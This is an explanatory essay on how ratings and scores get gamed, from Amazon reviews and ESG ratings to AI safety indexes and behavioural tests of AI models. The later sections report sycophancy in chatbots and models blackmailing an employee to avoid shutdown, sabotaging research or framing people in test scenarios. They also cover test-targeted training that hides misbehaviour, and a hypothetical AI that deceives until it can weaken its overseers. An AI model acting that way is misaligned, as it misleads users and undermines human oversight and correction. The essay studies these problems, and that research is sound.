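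After sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when the recruiting began, it was above 20% two months after the recruiting ended. If most of the buyers had been sellers of good products who needed their first few customers, the bought reviews would have worked like harmless advertising, and ratings would have stayed high. Part of the rise in one-star reviews is automatic, because they make up a larger share once the bought five-star reviews stop arriving. That doesn't explain why ratings ended below their starting level, unless earlier campaigns that the research assistants missed had already inflated that level.

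Shoppers had little chance of spotting these products by their star ratings. The products averaged 4.4 stars when the research assistants first saw them, compared with 4.2 for competing products. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of their reviews, but each deletion took more than 100 days on average, and half of the campaigns lasted six days or less.

### Raters who want to avoid doing harm

Sellers can also influence the ratings that genuine customers leave. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions an eBay seller who, after an accidental mix-up, sent the buyer a cheque for more than the item had cost and asked them not to leave a negative comment. Other sellers retaliated against buyers who criticised them. eBay later changed its rules to prevent this, and research based on the economist Maryam Saeedi's thesis found that the overall quality of the marketplace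 improved as a result.

Ratings can lose information even when sellers can't retaliate for bad ones. In the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, neither side sees the other's rating before leaving its own. Yet the share of jobs with a perfect five-star rating grew from 33% to 85% in six years. Average ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which they had data over time.

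Public ratings might have risen because workers got better. To check, Filippas and colleagues used a second rating that the platform had introduced as an experiment and hidden from both workers and future employers. These private ratings fell on average while public ratings for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave at least four stars in public.

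Filippas and colleagues also trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the written comment, then applied it to later comments. The predicted ratings rose too, but by much less than the actual ratings, and the researchers attribute more than half of the six-year increase to inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. If written comments also became kinder for the same quality of work, inflation accounts for even more of the rise. The version published in 2022 is less exact, attributing "much of" the increase to inflation.

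Their explanation is that a bad rating becomes more damaging as good ones become more common. Four stars are mild praise when the average is 3.7, but may keep a worker from getting the next job when nearly everyone has five. An employer who would feel guilty about that gives five stars, which makes five-star ratings even more common.

A later policy change tested this explanation. After collecting private ratings for ten months, the platform began to publish them as averages over batches of jobs, so workers usually couldn't tell who had given which rating. Although employers had little retaliation to fear, the private ratings immediately began to rise, while the tone of written comments changed little. Employers apparently wanted to avoid harming the workers as well as to protect themselves. They had rated more candidly before the private ratings could affect hiring, and the ratings then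 began to inflate even though the workers hadn't gamed them.

An inflated rating can still be useful to someone who knows how to read it. Suppose buyers complain about 1% of a good seller's transactions and 10% of a bad seller's. Both sellers look excellent, but the good one has a 78% chance of completing 25 transactions without a complaint, compared with 7% for the bad one. Using a model fitted to eBay data and a survey, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) find in *Learning from Online Ratings* that buyers could identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time after 25 transactions, despite biased ratings. This is a serious objection to the idea that inflation makes ratings worthless, but it depends on sellers completing 25 transactions under one name.

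### Starting again under a new name

Changing identity online may take only a few keystrokes, and a bad record disappears with the old name. Friedman and Resnick cite a woman who pretended to have an eating disorder to gain sympathy in an online support group. When the members discovered the lie, she joined other groups and told them different stories.

Their model shows why this also harms honest people. Players meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheaters get 0 each. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up the moves made under any name in earlier rounds. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves for good and new players take their place.

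If players can't change their names, a mild punishment is enough to deter cheating. The other players cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous round, and the offender must cooperate while they do so to restore her reputation. Cheating gains her 1 now, because she gets 2 instead of 1. If she is still playing in the next round, she loses 2, because she gets −1 instead of 1. If a share α of the players leaves each round, her expected loss is 2(1 − α). Cheating brings no net gain as long as this loss is at least 1, which means that no more than half of the players leave each round.

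This punishment fails if players can change names freely. An offender can take a new name, and because the others treat her as an innocent newcomer, she can gain another 2 by cheating again. Established players can deter this by cheating newcomers at first, as long as the newcomers put up with it, because an old name is then worth keeping. But they cheat honest newcomers too, and each time the pair gets a total of 1 instead of 2.

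Friedman and Resnick considered whether a different rule could avoid this waste. For example, players could distrust newcomers only when an established player had misbehaved in the previous round. In theory, this rule gives full cooperation, but a few malicious players or accidental wrong moves are enough to disrupt that cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with a small, steady rate of such mistakes, no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than distrusting every newcomer.

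In *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues measured how much less buyers will pay a seller who has no reputation yet. An established eBay dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and others under new names. Buyers were willing to pay more when he used his usual name, by 8.1% of the selling price. Because the same man sold both sets, the discount for the new names had nothing to do with his honesty.

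A marketplace could charge an entry fee for each name. People could then trust newcomers, because a fresh start would cost money, but the fee would keep out anyone who expected to gain little from taking part. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single pseudonym for each marketplace or forum. An issuer would guarantee that nobody got two, and encryption would keep the pseudonym separate from the person's real identity. Users couldn't escape their record within that marketplace or forum, even if some of its ratings were unfair.

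### Counting the buyers who say nothing

A disappointed buyer who doesn't want to leave a bad rating may leave none. A seller's percentage of positive ratings leaves out these buyers, which may help explain why the percentages on eBay are so high. The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, cited by Filippas and colleagues, found that the median eBay seller had 100% positive feedback and that a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21%.

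Nosko and Tadelis instead divided a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, including those that buyers didn't rate. Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales and get no negative ratings, but 90 of the first seller's buyers leave a positive rating and only 50 of the second's do. Both sellers score 100% if unrated sales are left out, but 90% and 50% if they are included.

Nosko and Tadelis tested the measure by changing the order of eBay's search results so that some buyers saw more offers from sellers who scored well on it. According to a summary by the business school Chicago Booth, these buyers were significantly more likely than a control group to buy on eBay again. Later purchases served as a held-out check on the measure, and the result suggests that eBay already had information about bad experiences that its published ratings left out.

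The measure may have worked partly because sellers weren't trying to raise it. If eBay openly ranked sellers by it, they would have a reason to pester every buyer who hadn't left a rating, and they could raise this score by buying reviews, just as they can raise an ordinary score.

### Chatbots trained on approval

A buyer who rates a seller knows whether the goods arrived, but people who ask a chatbot for advice often can't tell whether the answer was right. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) point out in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* that users are left to find the errors themselves. Developers nevertheless train chatbots on users' approval of answers, usually through a reward model.

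Training a chatbot on people's ratings can turn a weak preference for agreement into a strong habit. Suppose that 55% of the time, people prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that doesn't. A standard reward model learns to score the agreeing answer higher by the logarithm of the odds, ln(55/45), or about 0.2. The developer then trains the chatbot to get a high score, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(0.2/β). A chatbot that originally agreed half of the time would agree 88% of the time if β were 0.1, and 98% of the time if β were 0.05.

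OpenAI had to deal with such a case in April 2025. It withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, a few days after release because the model had started to flatter users and agree with them too readily. By OpenAI's own account, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened another reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Users' approval had therefore served both as part of the training target and as part of the check on the result, so the check was likely to miss this fault. (A specific test for sycophancy would help, though developers could end up training towards that too.)

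Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how common sycophancy was and how it affected users. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had voted that each poster was in the wrong. In 51% of cases, the models answered that the poster was not at fault. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in another set of statements, which covered behavior such as deception and harm to relationships. Both rates exclude answers that took no clear side, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

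Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments, which depend less on any particular model. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute in which the forum had judged one person to be wrong, and imagined being that person. They saw an AI answer that either supported the person's actions or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had set up one version to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial models did, and another to be less sycophantic. The table shows how people who got the sycophantic answers differed from the others. Points are on a scale from 1 to 7.

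| | Imagined dispute | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

In both experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The effects hardly changed when Cheng and colleagues adjusted for participants' personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. One possible reason people were less willing to make amends is that the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

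The experiments measured what people intended to do after a single session, so they don't show that anyone apologised less often in real life. In the live chats, nobody had heard the other side of the conflict, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The findings on trust don't depend on whether they should have. People gave higher marks to an AI that approved of most things they did, and its approval was little evidence of whether they were right.

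Checking customers' ratings against whether they return can be misleading. eBay buyers who came back had probably received what they paid for, but chatbot users may come back for the flattery. If so, a developer who compared thumbs-up ratings with return visits would find that they agreed, because flattery had raised both.

### Making trust the goal

One proposal in AI safety would give a very capable AI the goal of maximising the total trust that adults place in it over time. The argument is that trust builds slowly and a single exposed lie can destroy it. A swindler can accept that risk because he needs his clients' trust only until he has their money. An AI that valued trust for its own sake would need to keep it, and honesty is easier to sustain indefinitely than deception.

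Whether honesty earns more trust than deception over time depends on the chance of exposure and on how much weight the AI gives to future trust. Suppose honesty earns the trust of 60% of people every year, while deception earns 90% until someone exposes it and nothing afterwards. Let p be the chance of exposure after each year and δ the weight that the AI gives to next year's trust relative to this year's. The expected total is 0.6/(1 − δ) for honesty and 0.9/(1 − δ(1 − p)) for deception. With δ at 0.95, honesty has the higher total only if p is above about 2.6%. With δ at 0.99, that threshold falls to about 0.5%.

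A more patient AI therefore has more reason to be honest, but for any δ below 1, a good enough liar does better by lying. A capable AI could also behave honestly until it had reduced p, the risk of exposure, by becoming a better liar or by weakening the people who might expose it. If δ were 1, even a tiny constant risk of exposure would be enough to deter lying, but trust in the distant future would count as much as trust today. The AI might then imprison everyone now to prevent a war, expecting later generations to be grateful.

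The argument also assumes that exposure is possible and that it matters. People often stay loyal to politicians they know are liars if they think those politicians are on their side. Sycophancy is even harder to expose, because telling someone they handled a quarrel well may involve no false statement that anyone can check. If an AI could return under a new name after a scandal, it could escape its bad reputation in the same way as Friedman and Resnick's cheats. Attaching trust to a lasting brand would make that harder, though the AI might then try to put its brand on products that people already trusted for other reasons.

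A better version of the proposal counts only justified trust over the long term, so trust that the AI won through threats, bribes, drugs or lies wouldn't count. This deals with the objections above if someone can tell which trust is justified. A list of forbidden methods won't be enough, because an AI can win unjustified trust through flattery without using any of them. A panel of experts could judge each case, but their verdict would be another opinion, and the AI would have a reason to please them. A rule that the AI must always be honest would help only if someone could measure honesty, which was the original problem.

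Later events sometimes show whether users were right to trust a chatbot. Suppose it answers 100 questions about things like tomorrow's weather, users rely on 90 of the answers, and 70 of the 100 turn out to be right. Users then relied on at least 20 wrong answers. A developer could reward the chatbot when users rely on right answers and penalise it when they rely on wrong ones, so that admitting uncertainty would improve its score. This would be better than a thumbs-up button, but it requires a record of which answers were right. There may never be such a record for a question such as whether to apologise to a sister after a quarrel. A chatbot trained this way could become very reliable about the weather and still tell users what they want to hear about their quarrels.

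## Scores built from what organisations disclose: ESG ratings and AI developer indexes

Most investors will probably never visit a company's plants or meet its workers, so those who care how it behaves often rely on environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. These score companies on matters such as pollution, the treatment of workers and the oversight of managers. According to *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), the first ESG rating agency opened in France in 1983. By 2020, more than 3,000 investors with over $100 trillion in combined assets had signed a commitment to use ESG information in their decisions.

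Rating agencies get much of their evidence from what companies publish about themselves, often under voluntary standards. A company that wants a better rating can improve its conduct, but it can also publish more, be more selective about what it publishes, or move harmful activities somewhere the rating doesn't cover.

### How agencies assemble a rating

An ESG rating agency decides which attributes of a company to cover, picks indicators to measure each one, and combines the results with weights. Berg and colleagues obtained all 709 indicators behind the ratings of six agencies and sorted them into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying. A simple weighted sum of the category scores reproduced the original ratings with an accuracy of 79% to 99%.

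Each of these choices can change the result. A chemical company might score 30 out of 100 for emissions, 50 for labour practices and 80 for board oversight. An agency that weights these at 40%, 30% and 30% would rate it 51. The table shows what the rating would be if the agency had made one choice differently.

| The agency's choice | Calculation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 | 51 |
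| Measures labour practices by court cases instead of staff turnover, and gets 90 | 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 | 63 |
| Leaves out emissions | 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 80 | 65 |
| Gives emissions half of the weight | 0.5 × 30 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.25 × 80 | 47.5 |

The company behaves in exactly the same way in all four rows.

ESG rating agencies disagree a good deal. Berg and colleagues compared six agencies' 2014 ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Agreement was weakest on governance, with an average correlation of 0.30. According to the journal's summary of the study, the agencies rarely gave a company opposite verdicts, but they differed enough to make it hard to tell the leaders from average performers.

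Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, differences in scope (which attributes an agency covers) for 38%, and differences in weights for only 6%. The exact split depends on which indicators are treated as measuring the same thing. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap between the agencies and attributed all of the disagreement to scope. But they got consistent results with another organisation's list of categories, and similar results with data from 2017.

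They also found a halo effect: a company that does well in one category is more likely to get high scores from the same agency in the others. This effect explains 15% of the variation in category scores. A company that impressed an agency with its climate policy might therefore get a higher score for its labour practices too.

Rating agencies can disagree even if every company reports honestly and none tries to influence its rating, so disagreement isn't evidence of gaming. But it does weaken the incentive to improve, since a company gets mixed signals about what investors will value. It also makes it risky to tie a chief executive's bonus to a single rating, because she could raise that rating while neglecting problems that other agencies would have caught. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ratings across agencies because that would fix an imperfect measure in place, and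 companies could then learn to manipulate it.

### Publishing more, and choosing what to publish

Some indicators record only whether a company has published something, such as a human rights policy or its carbon emissions. A company can satisfy these without changing anything else it does.

*Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2022) compared the companies in 147 self-described ESG mutual funds in the United States with those in 2,428 other funds run by the same financial institutions between 2010 and 2018. The companies in the ESG funds had more violations of labour and environmental laws, paid more in fines for them, and emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue. Yet these companies had higher ESG scores on average and were more likely to publish their emissions voluntarily.

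Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that a company's ESG score rose with how much it voluntarily disclosed and how much news coverage it received, but was not correlated with its legal record or its actual emissions. A fund manager who picked companies by score would therefore tend to pick the ones that disclosed a lot.

One objection is that ESG ratings aren't meant to measure virtue. The agency MSCI, for example, says that one aim of its ratings is to measure how well a company can withstand ESG risks, such as a carbon tax that would hurt its profits. To test this objection, Raghunandan and Rajgopal read the prospectuses of the 25 largest ESG funds and found that 22 gave ESG issues as reasons to buy or avoid shares without mentioning the financial consequences. This largely answers the objection for the funds, but not for the agencies, whose ratings may measure financial risk reasonably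 well while investors mistake them for ratings of conduct.

The study also doesn't show that any company gamed its score by publishing more. It compares different companies and doesn't follow any one company before and after it started publishing more. Earlier research it cites found that larger companies disclose more, so some firms may score highly mainly because they are large enough to employ people to write reports. The finding is still evidence that the scores have poor construct validity.

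Companies can also disclose selectively. A manufacturer might report falling emissions at its newest factory and say nothing about an older one. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, 2026) reviews earlier studies suggesting that voluntary disclosure of verifiable information is associated with better environmental performance, but that the relationship is ambiguous or reversed for general descriptions. Another study found that firms with poor environmental performance devoted more space to environmental topics.

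Greenwashing, or presenting a company as greener than it is, normally implies an intention to mislead. Calamai, Balalau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Greenwashing* that many cases result from mistakes by companies trying to follow the reporting standards. They cite a 2022 check by Australia's consumer regulator that found misleading environmental claims at 57% of 247 businesses. Some companies instead stay silent about their environmental impact to avoid accusations, which is known as greenhushing. A rating that penalises silence would mark down a greenhushing company even if its factories were among the cleanest in its industry.

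Calamai and colleagues reviewed 61 studies on detecting greenwashing automatically from text and found that no dataset of verified greenwashing cases exists. Researchers have instead trained software to recognise features such as vague promises or an overly positive tone. These features are also proxies, and nobody has checked them against proven cases.

### Selling the polluting plant

Suppose a company owns two plants, one that releases 900 tonnes of toxic chemicals a year and another that releases 100. If it sells the dirtier plant, its pollution falls by 90%. If the buyer runs the plant as before, the two plants still release 1,000 tonnes a year between them. A rating that covers only what a company owns would rise, and if the buyer is a private firm that no agency rates, no other company's rating would fall.

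Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing?*, found this pattern in 888 sales of polluting American plants between 2000 and 2020. They linked sale records to the Environmental Protection Agency's pollution data for each plant. After a sale, pollution at the sold plants changed no differently than at plants the companies kept. Buyers tended to face less environmental pressure than sellers. For example, they were more likely to be privately held and less likely to have an ESG rating.

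Sellers' environmental ratings rose by 160% on average and their overall ESG ratings by 103%. The size of these increases is hard to interpret without the starting values, because a rise from 10 to 26 out of 100 and one from 30 to 78 are both increases of 160%. Sellers also became about 5 percentage points less likely to face EPA enforcement; the average chance was 7%. This is less surprising than the higher ratings, since responsibility for a plant presumably passes to its new owner.

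Such a sale could have an innocent explanation. The seller might keep the plants it knew how to clean up and sell the others, or the buyer might cut production at its other plants after the purchase. Either way, the combined pollution of buyer and seller should have fallen, but Duchin and colleagues found that it did not. Many buyers were, or became, suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners of the sellers, which let the sellers keep using what the plants produced. Sellers also talked considerably more about improvements to their environmental policies in calls with investors after such sales than at other times.

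This is the clearest example of gaming in this section, because a separate measure of pollution stayed level while the ratings rose. The gaming required no fraud. Interviewed for *The Pollution Shell Game* (Moist, 2025), Xu calls the sales "perfectly legal" and says that the rating agencies are doing what they can. An agency could argue that its rating was accurate, since the seller did own less pollution. But the rating misleads investors who take it to mean that the company has reduced total pollution.

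A broader rating could also count harm elsewhere in the supply chain. In *Measuring ESG Risk in Supply Networks*, Arthur and Machado (2026) give each company a harm score from 0 to 100 and then look at the companies it trades with. Suppose a manufacturer buys only from a wholesaler with a score of 5, which buys from a mine with a score of 90. If the rating covers only direct suppliers, the manufacturer's supply-chain score is 5. If it also includes the mine, with harm at that distance counted at 80%, and uses the worst result, the score is 72.

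This would make it harder to hide a polluter behind a clean intermediary, but it requires information about who trades with whom, and companies could also game the way scores are combined. For example, if a rating used the average harm of a company's suppliers, a firm with one supplier at 90 could add nine small suppliers at 10 and lower its average to 18 without dropping the harmful one.

### Poorly rated firms that improved

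Ratings can also improve conduct. In *Shamed and Able*, Chatterji and Toffel (2007) studied more than 650 American firms as a major rating agency extended its ratings to more companies. They argued that a poor rating would shame a firm into improving, especially if it could do so cheaply, and the firms' later environmental performance supported this. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) also expected firms that stood to gain more from improving to respond more strongly.

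Some of the worst-rated firms may just have been unlucky and would have looked better the next year anyway. Because the agency decided when to start rating the additional firms, Chatterji and Toffel could better separate the effect of a rating from this kind of recovery.

These results don't directly contradict those on plant sales. In the study by Duchin and colleagues, a rise of one standard deviation in environmental pressure made a company 54% more likely to sell a polluting plant. It also made the company 9% to 31% more likely to close plants or take steps to reduce pollution. The same pressure produced both gaming and improvement, though the study's index of pressure included local politics and pension fund holdings as well as ESG coverage.

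Whether a company games its rating or improves its conduct depends partly on which is easier. In the earlier credit-score example, one third of the rise in the score was real. That share is h/(g + h), where g is gaming ability and h is the ease of improving, so it would rise to two thirds if improving became four times as easy. Higher stakes would increase both kinds of effort in the same proportion and leave the share unchanged. This account fits Chatterji and Toffel's finding that the firms with low-cost opportunities to improve improved most. It also fits the plant sales, which were more common at companies with complex structures and dispersed ownership, where outsiders find it harder to check what has changed.

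The American rating agency KLD gave companies separate marks for environmental "strengths" and "concerns". Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that the concerns summarised past environmental performance fairly well, and that firms with more of them had slightly more pollution and legal violations in later years. The strengths did not accurately predict pollution or violations. A firm that wants to remove a concern about pollution has a reason to pollute less, unless it can simply sell the polluting plant, but it may be able to gain a strength by adopting a new policy.

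The last condition matters for any study of ratings and conduct. If researchers add up pollution by company, a firm that sold a dirty plant looks the same as one that cleaned its plant up. They can tell the two apart only by following each plant after it changes hands.

### How the choice of rating decides who is greenwashing

Instead of looking for lies, a researcher can measure how far a company's disclosures outrun its performance. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki did this for 200 large European companies in energy, materials, industry and utilities, using data for 2023. They took each company's disclosure grade from CDP, an organisation that sends companies a standard climate questionnaire. They compared it with the company's carbon emissions per unit of revenue, after converting both to standard deviations from the average for its sector:

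gap = disclosure − performance

A positive gap counts as greenwashing. For example, a cement maker whose disclosure is 1 standard deviation better than average and whose emissions are 0.5 worse has a gap of 1 − (−0.5), or 1.5.

They then repeated the analysis on the same 200 companies, replacing the CDP grade with an environmental score from the data company LSEG. If LSEG placed the cement maker's disclosure 0.5 standard deviations below average, the company's gap would be −0.5 − (−0.5), or zero, and it would no longer count as a greenwasher. The table gives the estimated difference in the gap associated with each company feature. For renewable energy and investment, the figures show the difference associated with a value one standard deviation higher.

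| Feature of the company | Gap measured with CDP | Gap measured with LSEG |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a leading national share index | +0.78 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Uses more renewable energy | −0.31 | −0.26 |
| Puts more of its investment into environmental projects | −0.22 | −0.12 (not significant) |

Prominent companies appear to greenwash more when judged by CDP grades, perhaps because large investors press them to get good grades, but the difference disappears with LSEG scores. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki conclude that whether a study finds greenwashing depends on which rating it uses.

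The two versions of the gap agree less than their correlation of 0.54 suggests. Both subtract the same performance figure, so the correlation would be 0.5 even if the two disclosure scores were unrelated to each other and to emissions. Part of the disagreement may be legitimate, because CDP grades a company's own answers while LSEG assesses the company from outside.

The link with renewable energy appeared under both scores, but it partly results from how the emissions figure is calculated. That figure includes emissions from the electricity a company buys, and renewable electricity usually lowers it. The study also covers only one year, so it can't show that using more renewable energy causes a company's disclosures to match its performance.

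A positive gap doesn't prove that a company misled anyone, either. A steelmaker with very high emissions might report all of them accurately, get a good grade for disclosure and so have a wide gap. Calling that greenwashing would penalise the company for reporting honestly. Showing that a company misled people requires comparing a particular claim with the facts.

### Grades for AI developers

AI developers now receive similar scores. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades developers. The Summer 2026 edition covered nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains. The Winter 2025 edition covered eight companies with 35 indicators, and its highest overall grade was a C+. Because both the companies and the indicators changed, a slightly different grade in the newer edition would not by itself show that a company had become safer or less safe.

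The institute also sends the companies a survey, where they can describe practices they haven't made public. Suppose two developers protect whistleblowers equally well, but only one of them says so in the survey. The panel has to grade the other on its public documents and may well give it less credit. That is reasonable if the grade is meant to reflect what outsiders can verify. But the difference between the two grades would then measure cooperation with the institute, and a reader might mistake it for a difference in safety.

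A developer that starts answering the survey can raise its grade without changing how it works. This is gaming only if the answers exaggerate. If they are true, the grade has become more accurate. The grade alone doesn't show which has happened, and the panel can't easily find out without access to the company.

The Summer 2026 edition found that leading firms had weakened earlier commitments. A published commitment is a disclosure about future conduct, and it places little burden on a company until keeping it becomes inconvenient. An index that gives credit for the commitment immediately is partly rewarding a prediction that the company will keep it. If the company then weakens its policy and its grade falls, the lower grade reflects a real change, not gaming, though the earlier grade may have been too generous. Graders could reduce this problem by giving more credit for commitments that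 companies have already kept even when that was to their disadvantage.

#### When disclosure is the thing being measured

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, launched in October 2023 by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers of large AI models on how much they tell the public about matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of their products. ESG ratings and safety indexes use disclosure only as a proxy for other qualities, but this index is meant to measure disclosure itself. A developer that publishes more useful information to raise its score has therefore become more transparent.

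| Edition | Developers | Indicators | Source of evidence | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 100 | Researchers searched public information | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The same 100 | Developers submitted reports | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised | Reports by developers or, failing that, by the researchers | About 40 |

Much of the 21-point rise between the first two editions reflects new disclosure, which the researchers obtained by asking developers for it. On average, developers in the 2024 edition disclosed previously unpublished information relevant to 16.6 indicators. Each indicator is worth one point, so without this information the average score could have been as low as 41.4, only about 4 points above the 2023 figure. The indicators stayed the same, so the rise did not come from easier questions. Greater openness doesn't explain all of it, though,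 because the group of developers changed and they could now submit their own evidence.

This is an improvement in transparency, but it is little evidence about conduct. A developer that discloses what it pays the people who label its data gets the point whether the wages are high or low. Someone who used the index to rank developers by ethics would make the same mistake as an investor who treats a company's long sustainability report as evidence that its factories are clean.

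The average then fell by about 18 points in the 2025 edition. The researchers describe this as a decline in transparency, and some companies may well have become more secretive. But the researchers had also added indicators on how developers acquire data, how people use the models and how developers monitor that use, as well as companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. These changes can lower the average on their own. Suppose a developer satisfies 60 of 100 indicators, and the researchers replace 30 of them, including 20 that it had satisfied. If it satisfies only 5 of the new ones, its score drops to 45, even though it still publishes everything it did before.

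Comparing the same developers on the unchanged indicators separates the two effects. In the example, the developer satisfies 40 of the 70 unchanged indicators in both editions, so its whole 15-point drop comes from the new questions. If it had satisfied only 30 of those 70 in the second edition, it would actually have disclosed less.

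## Scores built from tests of AI models' behaviour

A test of an AI model's behaviour doesn't depend on users' opinions or the developer's account of the model. But people who read the score usually want to know how the model will behave in other situations, and the test can be a poor guide to that even if the tester and the developer are honest. The developer may have trained the model on situations very similar to the test, the test may mostly measure the model's capability, or the model may recognise that it is being tested.

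### Training close to the test

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios. In one, the model handles emails for an organisation. The emails show that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model fails the test if it uses the affair to stop him. In other scenarios, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

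*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its models. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios that imitated the structure of the tests, each giving an AI assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant declined the unethical option. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%.

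The researchers suspected that the responses gave too little reason for the good behaviour. In a second version, they gave Claude extra instructions for writing the responses, such as to be open about its uncertainty and oppose deception, then removed the instructions before training. The new responses contained more reasoning about ethics. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

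Training on the imitation scenarios cut the model's misbehaviour on the test to about one twentieth of its earlier rate, but it brought no improvement on Anthropic's held-out measure, an automated audit that covers a wider range of bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that such training is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. In the terms used earlier, the improvement on the test was mostly gaming, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone and Anthropic published the result itself.

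#### Training that carried over to other situations

The researchers had better results with "difficult advice" data, which looked much less like the tests. In this data, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and Claude answers in line with its constitution, Anthropic's document describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. The table compares this data with the imitation scenarios. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, typically words or parts of words.

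| Training data | Amount | Average rate on the three tests | Held-out audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitations of the tests, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% | No improvement |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% | No improvement |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% | Best result |

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted an answer to each user, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. Without this rewriting, the rate on the three tests was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

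They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. Few of these had anything to do with blackmail, and many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, but the blackmail rate still fell from 65% to 19%. This rate covers blackmail alone and comes from a different set of experiments, so it isn't comparable with the 22% average. In a further experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

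The researchers tried many versions of their data and judged them largely by the three tests, which weakens this evidence. The best of many versions probably owes a little of its score to luck. The tests were therefore not fully held out, even for the advice data, so the audit is better evidence that the advice data worked. However, Anthropic ran the audit on its own models and used an older version of the audit.

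Released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic used the imitation scenarios to train only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had the newer training. Those models also differ in other ways, so the comparison adds only weak support to the experiments' findings.

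#### An effect that faded with distance

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) reports a less encouraging result for training on documents. Midtraining is an extra stage between a model's first training on general text and its later training on tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that choose to behave well. A second copy got the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third got none. OpenAI then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

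OpenAI tested the copies in situations that were more and more remote from the documents:

- On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional scenarios, the copies came out in the expected order. The one with good examples did best and the one with bad examples did worst.
- On seven tests in chat form, the copies that had read about good and bad AIs mostly got similar scores, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. Blackmail was a partial exception, because the copy with good examples did better there. On another test, of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the copy with *bad* examples did better.
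- On tests where the model acts as an agent, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

If OpenAI had used only the multiple-choice questions, it would have concluded that good examples make a model behave better. The chat and agent tests suggest that the good examples mainly taught the model how to answer such multiple-choice questions. OpenAI suggests that both the good and the bad examples may have made the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model, which would explain why the bad examples did no harm.

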